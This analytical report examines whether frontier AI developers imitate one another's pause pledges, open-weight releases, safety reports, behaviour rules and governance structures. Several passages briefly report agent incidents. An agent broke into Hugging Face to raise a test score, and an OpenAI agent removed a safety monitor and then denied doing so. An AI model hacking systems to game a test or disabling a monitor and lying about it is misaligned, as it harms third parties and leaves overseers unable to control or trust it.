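Anthropic's main reason for the change was the collective action problem. It argued that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research, though it conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic added that one company might be unable to build the safeguards for more advanced models. It cited RAND's view that the highest of RAND's security levels isn't currently achievable and will probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining these safeguards loosely enough to meet easily, but it thought that would defeat their purpose.

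Another justification for the update, according to Williams and Freund, is that the old rules may have discouraged honesty. If the company found that a model had crossed a threshold, it could have faced huge costs or a pause, so it had a reason not to make that finding.

Critics complained that Anthropic had let people believe the pause commitment was binding. In Anthropic's defence, the policy had always contained some kind of escape clause. The 2023 clause covered only an extreme emergency, but from October 2024 a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards whenever a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund conclude that all of Anthropic's commitments were therefore conditional in principle.

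That is only a partial defence. Few readers would give a footnote more weight than the policy's opening description of itself, and Williams and Freund note that Anthropic failed to correct the impression. Anthropic also didn't use the footnote, but rewrote the policy before it faced the choice the footnote was for. Critics can fairly say that the company withdrew a promise when keeping it looked likely to become expensive, even though it did so openly and explained why.

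Williams and Freund were at first "rather negative" about the new version but became more positive as they studied it. They had never thought Anthropic likely to pause, so they saw the change as a smaller loss than other critics did. They thought the realistic alternative was to keep the commitment and then use the escape clause, which would have tempted the company to understate the risk it was adding. They preferred an honest policy with more published information. But they thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum level of spending on its safety goals, or board approval before releasing models above a certain capability. They also argued that a company that blames a collective action problem should push harder for regulation.

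### Did rivals follow the retreat?

If other developers were following Anthropic, we would expect them to have weakened their own pause commitments soon after February 2026. Williams and Freund feared that rivals would do this without also adopting the new reports.

The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally. At least one of its reviewers called this a moving goalpost that had undermined safety frameworks in general. The finding doesn't show that the other companies all followed version 3.0, because the institute's summary doesn't date each company's change, and the documents that GovAI dated don't fit that sequence.

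OpenAI introduced its clause ten months before Anthropic's rewrite. Google DeepMind first made its safeguards depend on other companies a year before the rewrite, then softened that language in September 2025. Meta's first framework already included its test of whether a model uniquely enables a catastrophe, so any weakening of Meta's pledge would have to come from a later version. The institute urges both DeepMind and Anthropic to reverse their "backsliding" on pause commitments, but its main recommendations to OpenAI and Meta include nothing similar.

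The dates fit better with imitation of an earlier and much less noticed decision, Anthropic's broadening of its escape clause in October 2024. DeepMind added its line less than four months later, and OpenAI added its clause two months after that. OpenAI's wording also resembles Anthropic's. Both describe another developer that reaches a dangerous level of capability without "equivalent" or "comparable" safeguards, and both promise some public acknowledgement. This doesn't prove imitation, because all the companies faced the same competition, and four of the six published their frameworks in the same month, around the Paris summit. But Anthropic's exception seems to have spread along with its policy, and OpenAI at least probably had that exception in mind when it wrote its own.

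There is little evidence that rivals have copied the new reports. When version 3.0 came out, Williams and Freund wrote that no other frontier developer explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. Four months later, the institute's highlights of each company's progress included no similar report or roadmap from any of Anthropic's rivals, although those lists are short. If such reports become common, imitation won't be the only explanation, because Californian law and the European code of practice call for much of the same information.

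By mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. The institute found that all of these offers depended on developers in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time on terms everyone could verify, and none of the companies offered to stop first.

### Pauses that nobody had promised

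Then companies did pause training without waiting for one another. In July 2026, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, while trying to improve its score on a cybersecurity test. According to *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026), OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said the breach had forced the company to pause training. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. Two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks after its own incidents (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

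Those pauses followed incidents, but on 30 November Anthropic announced one that it said did not. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company had delayed training its next-generation model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and might extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January. Its shares rose about 7% when the market opened. One morning's trading doesn't prove much, but investors evidently didn't see a six-week delay as a disaster, which counts against the argument that a company can't afford to slow down alone. They might have reacted very differently to a delay of a year.

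OpenAI's leaders published a similar call for restraint within hours. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's article *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), they wrote that common safety standards were needed so that more cautious companies wouldn't fall behind, and that OpenAI's own pause in September had hurt its competitive position. They suggested basing capability thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But OpenAI's chief scientist admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies, so it would be a poor way for developers to check each other's compliance with a shared limit.

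Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sees his company's voluntary steps as part of a race to the top. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) accepts that competition can also drive standards down, that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that leading speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is a bad bargain because Anthropic's safety standards are still far too low and its race for capability encourages others to race. Amodei himself says Anthropic could still influence rivals from second place, though less strongly.

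A voluntary delay protects people while it lasts, but rivals can't plan around it as they could around a reliable promise. Anthropic has kept its freedom of action. In April 2026 it added a line to its policy clarifying that it may pause in cases the policy doesn't cover, and the current wording is that it "would strongly consider" doing so. Amodei hopes to formalise the latest steps over time. On 2 December, two days after he announced the delay, Anthropic still listed the July version of the policy as current.

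## Openness: model weights, safety reports and published rules of behaviour

A company can't take back a model's weights once people have downloaded them, whereas it can end a pause at any time. Safety reports and published rules of behaviour are easier to change or abandon. Publishing them also does a company less commercial harm, because weights give rivals the product itself, while a safety report mostly exposes the company to criticism.

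### Who gives away model weights

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write plausible news stories, and withheld the full version because people might use it for spam and disinformation. It first released a version less than a tenth of the size, then two larger ones, and finally the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI called this a staged release and hoped other researchers would consider doing the same.

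Few developers copied OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2. In August 2019, two recent Brown University graduates published their own recreation of the full model, using about $50,000 worth of computing. Salesforce released a model of similar size all at once that September. Holding back a model delays access only until someone else builds an equivalent, which took six months for GPT-2.

OpenAI lost little income from the delay because it had nothing to sell yet. In 2020 it began charging for access to GPT-3 over the internet and kept the weights private. From then on, it had both safety and commercial reasons for secrecy, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

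In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week someone had leaked them. That July it made Llama 2 free for most commercial uses, although companies with more than 700 million monthly users had to ask for a licence. In *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued on principle that open models would spread the benefits of AI and let more people check them for flaws. He also had commercial reasons. Meta doesn't depend on selling access to models, so giving them away costs it less than it would cost OpenAI, and Zuckerberg didn't want Meta to rely on a competitor's AI as it had relied on Apple's phones.

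One way to separate the two kinds of reason is to see what a company does when openness becomes worse for its business. In July 2025, after a disappointing reception for Llama 4 and while Meta was spending heavily to catch up, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Meta released its next major model, Muse Spark, in April 2026 without the weights, though it said it hoped to open later versions. Zuckerberg's stated concern was safety, and he may have been sincere, but the change also came when Meta had more to lose by helping its rivals.

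### DeepSeek's example

The clearest case of one company's release changing what others did is DeepSeek's R1. The Chinese developer published the model's weights on 20 January 2025. R1 came close to OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and coding tests. DeepSeek charged $2.19 for a million tokens (word fragments) of output, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1, about 27 times as much. The licence let anyone run R1 and sell access to it, so customers didn't have to depend on DeepSeek.

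DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that openness was more a cultural choice than a commercial one. But he also gave reasons that make good business sense for a company trying to catch up: openness earned DeepSeek respect, helped it attract talented staff and gave away little, because a closed model's lead is temporary.

Robin Li, chief executive of the Chinese search company Baidu, had defended closed models for years. But less than a month after R1 came out, Baidu promised to release the weights of its next main model, and it did so in June. Eleven days after R1's release, a Reddit user asked OpenAI's Sam Altman whether OpenAI would publish weights. He answered that he thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different strategy, but that some colleagues disagreed and it wasn't the top priority.

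In August 2025 OpenAI released two gpt-oss models, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. They were weaker than its best products, so OpenAI was giving away models that customers had less reason to pay for. Judging by Altman's answer and the dates, DeepSeek probably influenced the decision, though OpenAI may have wanted to win back developers already using Llama and other open models.

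Because anyone can retrain an open model to remove its safeguards, OpenAI also took the unusual precaution of first trying to make the larger gpt-oss model as dangerous as it could in biology and cybersecurity. The model stayed below OpenAI's "high" threshold in both, and the researchers found that it added only slightly to the biological capabilities of existing open models. This last finding is an argument from marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what is already available, so competitors' earlier releases made OpenAI's own release easier to justify.

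A company that can't sell the best model can still attract users with one that is cheap and easy to adapt, and two releases in late 2026 fit this pattern. Mistral has given away some models but sold others, including its first Large model, without publishing their weights. In October it released the weights of Large 4, which has a trillion parameters, according to The Next Web. Amazon followed on 1 December with Ergo, which it presented as an American alternative to Chinese open models. The Rundown AI reported that Ergo cost a tenth as much as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and passed 65% of tasks on Amazon's own coding test, against 85% for Claude. Amazon can also rent users the computers to run Ergo.

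Chinese developers probably come closest to having a norm of open weights, because a developer that kept its model closed would be charging for something its rivals gave away. Even so, Alibaba has kept some of its largest models closed. The leading American companies have no such norm, since a company can keep its best model's weights private without losing customers to an equally good open model.

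### From model cards to system cards

Safety reports began as short documents called model cards. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), by Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed that each model come with a page or two explaining what it was for and how well it worked for different groups of people. A card for a face recognition model, for example, might give separate error rates for men and women with lighter and darker skin.

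System cards cover more than the model, because filters, instructions and user access also affect what a product does. OpenAI's card for GPT-4, published in March 2023, was about 60 pages long. It described how outside experts had tried to get dangerous help from the model and how OpenAI had changed the model in response.

The technical report that came with the card left out GPT-4's size, training data, computing power and training method. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time, though he expected safety to matter more later.

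Google made a similar change eight weeks later. It had published the size of its PaLM model in 2022, but it left the size of PaLM 2 out of its report on that model. Both companies faced the same competition, so Google might have done this anyway, but OpenAI had made it easier because keeping such details secret was no longer unusual.

By 2023, the leading developers were telling the public more about their models' dangers and less about how they had made those models. This suits them commercially, because a rival can use a training method to build a better model but gains much less from learning that someone else's model sometimes gives dangerous advice.

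In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 didn't need one because it wasn't a frontier model. The explanation suggests that OpenAI recognised a general expectation to publish system cards and was claiming an exemption. But OpenAI had decided for itself which models counted as frontier models, and GPT-4.1 was better at coding than the company's earlier GPT-4o, which had a card.

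OpenAI published some of GPT-4.1's safety results a month later, on a new web page for safety results. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro that March and published its model card about three weeks afterwards. When xAI released Grok 4 in July, it became the third developer in four months to launch an important model without a safety report. There is no good evidence that the three copied one another, and they could equally have launched without reports because they were all in a hurry. In each case the main immediate penalty was bad press, which OpenAI and Google reduced by publishing some safety information late.

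Practice in 2026 still varies widely. The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic a B+ for information sharing and gave OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B−, while none of the other six companies scored above a D+. Besides safety reports, the grades cover matters such as how companies report incidents and what they tell legislators. The institute also urged OpenAI to assess the risks of using a new model widely inside the company before doing so. Staff may use a model for months before launch, so a system card published at launch comes too late to warn anyone about the risks of that use.

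### What the Foundation Model Transparency Index measures

A group of universities led by Stanford publishes the most detailed comparison of what companies disclose. Its index gives developers of foundation models, the large models on which other products are built, one point for each of 100 items of information they disclose. The items cover how a company makes its model, what the model can do and what happens once people use it.

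The first edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in 2023, covered ten companies, and the best scores were only 47 to 54, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. The latest edition, from December 2025, covers thirteen companies. Their average score is 40, according to Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025), down from 58 in the previous edition. FoxxeLabs' *Stanford AI Index 2026* (2026) repeats the figure of 58 but wrongly dates the fall to 2026.

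Disclosure probably fell less than the average score did. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added new indicators and made several old ones stricter, so a company could lose points without disclosing less. It also scored some secretive companies for the first time. Two of these, xAI and the image company Midjourney, got 14 each. Without them the average would be about 45.

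For Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, submitted reports about their own models. The researchers wrote the reports for the other six, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI. A company that fills in its own report can point to information that others would miss or disclose something new to gain a point, so the two groups' scores aren't perfectly comparable.

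Some of the decline is real, though. Meta, whose score fell from 60 to 31, had published a long technical paper about Llama 3 but none about Llama 4. Llama 4's weights were open, but open weights reveal little about a model's origins. Someone who downloads a model can run and change it without learning what data the company trained it on.

IBM scored 95. If one company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business, the others can't easily claim that disclosure is impossible. But IBM sells mainly to large organisations, which may value a well-documented model more than a slightly better one. It also isn't competing to build the most capable model, so it gives up less by describing its data and methods than a company that is.

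Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* concludes that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company prioritises it, rather than on industry-wide incentives. If so, the industry has no general norm of transparency, only a narrower expectation that companies will publish some account of a major model's risks. An average transparency score can hide this distinction because it gives a missing safety test the same weight as a missing figure for energy use.

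### Rules for how a model should behave

Developers also publish rules for how their models should act. In 2022, Google DeepMind wrote 23 rules for Sparrow, an experimental chatbot. In May 2023, Anthropic published the first constitution for Claude, a list of principles it used in training. The list drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, Apple's terms of service and DeepMind's rules for Sparrow. Anthropic credited all of these sources, which makes this a documented case of a developer borrowing from a rival.

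OpenAI published its first Model Spec a year later, in May 2024. By February 2025 it had put the document under a licence that lets anyone copy it without permission, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails*. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that people should be able to understand and help shape how AI behaves. Publishing the rules also has a commercial benefit, since businesses building on a model want to know what it will refuse to do.

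In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a much longer constitution, which explains the reasons behind its principles so that Claude can apply them in unforeseen situations. The constitution is free to copy. Microsoft published a draft code that September, and OpenAI published a revised Model Spec in October.

| | Anthropic's constitution, January 2026 | Microsoft's draft code, September 2026 | OpenAI's Model Spec, October 2026 |
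|---|---|---|---|
| Main approach | Good character and judgement, with a few absolute limits | Human control comes first | Rules of action, organised around five values |
| Correction and shutdown | Claude may object but must not undermine legitimate oversight | The model must never resist | The model must actively support both |
| Use in training | Already used | Planned, after public comments | A goal that current models don't fully meet |

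OpenAI has updated its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions, so they need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The company also dropped most of its rules about style. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) says that OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users direct the work within the limits set by both.

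*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the old and new texts line by line. Much of the detail in the spec concerns what a model should do when its judgement differs from the user's. If a user wants to send an angry email, for example, the model can point out that they might regret it, but it shouldn't treat its own prediction as the user's decision. It also must not bypass a restriction by handing the task to another AI, and it should treat the side effects of its actions as real even when it seems to be in a test, unless explicitly told otherwise.

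Some changes went the other way. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI moved the rule about controlling side effects from the highest level of authority to one that users can override. He also regrets that OpenAI removed the sections telling the model to love humanity and be curious, which he thinks the company mistook for matters of style.

Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its AI models is 37 pages long and will guide models from 2027 onwards (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). It prohibits models from hiding their reasoning (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*). Under the draft, a model that breaks the code has failed its task, even if it got the result the user wanted.

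### Did the companies copy one another's rules?

The three documents agree most closely about human control, and two news reports connect them to Anthropic. 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026) describes OpenAI's revision as echoing Anthropic's constitutional approach. BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, called the code a constitution of sorts.

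The resemblance is fairly loose for OpenAI. Both companies moved from detailed instructions towards broad values and explanations in the same year, with Anthropic nine months ahead. But OpenAI already had its own document and kept its basic structure. Mowshowitz thinks the gap between the two approaches has widened, if anything, because Anthropic emphasises character and OpenAI still relies on rules. The companies had also run into the same problem. A list of instructions works reasonably well for a chatbot that answers questions, but an agent that works alone for hours will face many situations the list doesn't cover.

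The case for influence on Microsoft is stronger, although some of that influence took the form of disagreement. Anthropic's constitution says the company is "deeply uncertain" about whether Claude could have moral status. Microsoft's draft states that its AI is "not conscious" and rejects the idea that models might deserve welfare or rights. Microsoft would have had less reason to include that passage if no competitor had taken a different view.

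Microsoft had been working on its draft for five or six months by mid-September, so it must have started in March or April. The July attack on Hugging Face by roughly 700 OpenAI agents, which Suleyman called a "warning shot", therefore can't have been the original reason for writing the draft, though it may have made it stricter or more urgent. Anthropic's new constitution had come out two or three months before Microsoft started.

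Since Anthropic and OpenAI both allow others to copy their published rules of behaviour, a company that borrowed whole passages would have no legal reason to disguise them, and anyone could find them by comparing the documents. None of the reports on the 2026 texts mentions shared passages. Developers have probably copied the idea of publishing such rules more than the contents.

Publishing rules loses a company few sales, but it gives critics a standard that the company chose for itself. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that a week before revising its Model Spec, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. Critics don't need to argue about whether this was acceptable, because the Model Spec requires honesty. But OpenAI decides what to do about the violation, and it had already said that its models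 don't yet fully reflect the document.

Suleyman told Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief*, that coordination on safety would require companies to reveal to third parties how capable their models are. This would demand more of a company than publishing a code of conduct, since the company might have to admit how far ahead of or behind its competitors it was.

### Restricted release after Mythos

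In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it would not sell to the general public. The model could find unknown flaws in software and write programs to exploit them without human help. The Future of Life Institute reports that the model found thousands of these flaws, in virtually every major operating system and web browser, sometimes for less than $50 a run. Anthropic gave access to about fifty organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, so that they could repair important software before criminals had a similar tool.

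This was a staged release like that of GPT-2, and it involved some of the same people, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the GPT-2 paper. The evidence of danger was much stronger this time, because Mythos had already found real flaws, whereas OpenAI in 2019 was mostly worried about what people might do with fluent text.

The restriction was also more expensive, since Anthropic had paying customers who would have wanted its best model. It promised up to $100 million in free use for the organisations that took part. But limiting access also brought publicity, reduced the demand on scarce computing power, and made it harder for competitors to train their own models on Mythos's answers. These commercial advantages made the decision less of a sacrifice than it might seem, though they don't show that the security concern was a pretext.

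OpenAI had already started a milder version of this arrangement in February 2026, two months before the Mythos announcement. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme let people who verified their identity use its models for more sensitive security work. A week after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI expanded the programme and offered vetted defenders a special model, GPT-5.4-Cyber. Anthropic's decision may have affected the timing or publicity of the expansion, but a week is very little time to create both a model and a system for vetting its users.

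OpenAI initially restricted the release of a later model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). By then the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, a version of its technology with stronger safeguards that it had released to the public in June. The Future of Life Institute describes the restrictions on OpenAI's model, called Sol, as similar. OpenAI therefore had a much more pressing reason to limit its release than Anthropic's example, because it had just seen the government force a competitor to withdraw a model it had released too freely.

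Anthropic may still have influenced OpenAI indirectly, through the government. Mythos alarmed officials, bankers and technology executives, and Anthropic had shown that a developer could give a dangerous model to selected users first. In 2023 the British government had asked every developer to do what Anthropic had already done. To show that American officials did the same with OpenAI, we would need to know whether they had Mythos in mind when they approached it. A simpler test is whether OpenAI restricts a comparable model when no government has asked it to.

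Restricting access has since become cheaper. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* describes how Anthropic released the same underlying model under two names in November 2026. Anyone can buy Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations working in those fields can apply for Mythos. Anthropic can now keep the more dangerous version from the public without giving up most of its sales, so a competitor could copy this arrangement and lose much less revenue than it would under the one Anthropic adopted in April.

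## Corporate form and who can overrule investors

A company that delays a model or restricts who can buy it gives up revenue, and its investors may object. How much their objection counts depends on who elects the directors, what the directors must legally consider, and who can sue them. Frontier developers differ on all of these, and OpenAI has had three structures.

| Company and form | Who elects the directors | What directors follow when safety and returns conflict | Who can enforce this |
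|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind | Stockholders, with the two founders holding about half the votes | The company's long-term value, as they judge it | Stockholders |
| OpenAI as a nonprofit, 2015–2019 | The existing directors | The charitable mission | State attorneys general |
| OpenAI with a capped-profit subsidiary, 2019–2025 | The nonprofit's existing directors | The charitable mission | State attorneys general |
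| OpenAI as a public benefit corporation, since October 2025 | The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation | The mission alone on safety and security, a balance on everything else | State attorneys general and larger stockholders |
| Anthropic, a public benefit corporation | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most, and the founders control the other seats | A balance that they strike themselves | Larger stockholders |

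### Google DeepMind and the ordinary company

Directors of an ordinary American company owe their loyalty to the company and its stockholders, but they still have room to be cautious. Courts rarely second-guess a decision that directors made honestly and on good information, so Alphabet's board could hold back a model for a year if it believed an accident would cost the company more than the delay.

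The board would be in a weaker legal position if it admitted that the delay was bad for stockholders even in the long run and delayed anyway for humanity's sake. In 2010 a Delaware court ruled against the founders of the classified advertising site craigslist, who had tried to limit eBay's power as a stockholder to protect the site's public-service culture. The court held that people who choose to form a for-profit company must run it for its stockholders' benefit.

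Under Delaware law, harm to outsiders matters to directors' duties only if it in turn hurts the company. A Meta stockholder argued that Meta's directors should consider the harm its products did to the wider economy, because most stockholders also own shares in many other companies. A Delaware court dismissed the case in 2024, ruling that directors are responsible for the value of their own company.

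Google DeepMind is a unit of Google, a subsidiary of Alphabet, so it has no outside stockholders and no independent board. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed to set up an ethics board, but it never disclosed who was on it. DeepMind's leaders then spent years negotiating for more legal independence, and the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had turned them down. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group.

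If DeepMind's chief executive wanted to stop a launch and Google's chief executive disagreed, Google's would have the final say. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear whether any internal body at DeepMind could halt a release without executives' agreement.

### OpenAI's first two structures

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015, partly so that nobody would have a financial claim on its research. A nonprofit has no owners, and its donors don't get a vote. Its directors choose their successors and have a duty to serve its charitable purpose.

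Donors may not be able to sue, either. According to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*, the law usually leaves it to state authorities to enforce a charity's obligations, and Musk's suit did not settle whether donors can sue, because a jury found in 2026 that he had filed too late.

By 2019 OpenAI needed far more money for computing than donors were likely to give, so it created a subsidiary that could take investment. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary, and OpenAI warned investors in writing that its duty to the mission came before any duty to make a profit. Most directors couldn't hold a financial stake, and only those without one could vote when the mission conflicted with investors' interests. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year and reportedly another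 $10 billion in 2023, but did not get a seat on the board.

On paper, it's hard to design a board much freer of investors than this one.

### Five days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four of its six members made the decision: Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Brockman, the chairman, lost his board seat and resigned from the company.

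Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, who had changed his mind, signed a letter threatening to leave. Many also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. On 21 November the company announced Altman's return. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo stayed on the board.

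Nobody legally overruled the board, but Microsoft had influence without a vote because OpenAI's staff could go and work there. If the board had kept Altman out, it would have controlled a company with hardly any staff, while Microsoft, its main investor, would have had both its former employees and a licence to its technology.

It's less clear that the board was choosing safety over profit. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for the new board, attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust and concluded that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused it. Toner later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, among other things. At the Musk trial, Sutskever testified that he had spent months gathering evidence of what he called a pattern of deception by Altman. The trust and safety explanations overlap,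 because directors can't supervise safety if they can't trust what the chief executive tells them.

### What the attorneys general required

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its subsidiary into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. The nonprofit would have received shares in exchange. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it operates, supervise charities. After talks with them, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control.

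The restructuring went through in October 2025. The Next Web gives the nonprofit's share as about 26% and Microsoft's as 27%, with employees and other investors owning the rest. The attorneys general agreed not to oppose it on several conditions:

- The OpenAI Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission and must ignore stockholders' returns.
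- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or stop a release, even one that would otherwise be permissible.
- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can attend the company's board meetings but isn't a member of its board.
- Within a year, the Foundation must have at least two directors, including Kolter, who aren't also directors of the company.
- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about major changes to its governance.

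The condition about ignoring returns is much stricter than ordinary benefit-corporation law. If staff wanted another month to test a model's ability to help with cyberattacks, the directors couldn't lawfully refuse on the grounds that a competitor was about to launch. But the directors are the first to decide which questions are about safety. Putting advertisements in a chatbot looks commercial, and testing for bioweapons is plainly about safety, but a feature that makes lonely users spend more time talking to the model is harder to classify. The directors would profit from calling it commercial, at least through the company's success.

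The Foundation also isn't independent of the company. When the restructuring closed, all its directors except Kolter were also directors of the company, so they were mostly supervising themselves. The Foundation's stake in the company was worth about $130 billion. If the committee blocked a product and the company's value fell by 10%, the Foundation would have about $13 billion less to spend on charity. Its directors might well accept that loss, but it would still be a reason not to block the product.

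Management can still override the staff group that advises it on risk, a power that the Future of Life Institute recommends removing. If management overrode the group's objection to a dangerous release, the committee would have to notice and step in.

### Why the duty to balance is hard to enforce

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public, states that its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and its stated public benefit, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term good. Delaware law requires the same kind of balance from every public benefit corporation but doesn't specify how much weight each interest should get.

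Suppose a board approves a launch after four weeks of testing when its safety staff wanted eight. Under Delaware law, the directors have met their duty if they informed themselves, had no personal conflict of interest, and made a choice that some person of ordinary, sound judgement might approve. If they read the test results and discussed the risks, a court would almost certainly accept four weeks, and it would probably have accepted eight too. A board that never asked for the test results would be at greater legal risk, so the duty has some effect on the process directors follow but puts little limit on their final decision.

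Only stockholders can bring such a case. The directors owe no enforceable duty to the people the public benefit is supposed to help, so a hospital that lost its records in an AI-assisted attack couldn't sue them for balancing interests badly. Stockholders who sue must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. At a listed company worth $1 trillion, 2% would be $20 billion, but a campaign group with a rich donor could buy the $2 million of shares it needs to sue.

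A lawsuit still might not be worth the trouble. A stockholder who won would more likely get a court order than damages, and Delaware's courts have hardly begun to interpret the duty. An investor could also use the duty to argue that the board had cared too much about humanity and too little about returns. The law requires a company to report on its public benefit only every two years and only to stockholders, without any outside standard unless the company chooses one.

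A company can also give up its benefit corporation status. Since 2020, a Delaware company has needed only its board's proposal and an ordinary majority of stockholders' votes to do so, unless its charter requires more. Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a benefit corporation in Nevada, which has a similar law. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had dropped the status by May 2024, without announcing it, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission. xAI has since merged with SpaceX, which Musk also controls, so anyone inside the company who wanted to put safety before growth would have to persuade him.

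### How Anthropic's Trust works

Anthropic tried to solve this problem by choosing who does the balancing. In September 2023 it announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds a single Class T share. The share has no economic value but lets the Trust elect and remove a majority of the board. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, serve one-year terms and elect their own successors.

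According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), Anthropic's filing gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. If they thought a launch was reckless, they could advise against it and, if that failed, replace the directors who had allowed it, but by then the model might have been on sale for weeks.

The Trust hasn't always used even the power it has. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the most detailed public count of the board before the share sale. The Trust could fill four of the seven seats, but one of its directors had resigned in May 2026 and the seat was still empty on 7 October. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by stockholders. The stockholders' directors included Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president. The Trust therefore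 went at least four months without the board majority it was entitled to, and the chief executive breaks ties.

When Anthropic announced the Trust, it said that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. loops found nothing in the company's charter that would allow this and concluded that the rule must be in the trust agreement, which wasn't public at the time. Outsiders therefore couldn't check how large the supermajority had to be, which matters a great deal because the Trust is meant to be a safeguard against stockholders.

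The share sale added another centre of power. According to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November. Its five classes of stock, which Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes in detail, divide up the votes like this:

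| Class | Holder | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on most matters, including the election of directors the Trust doesn't choose |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters |
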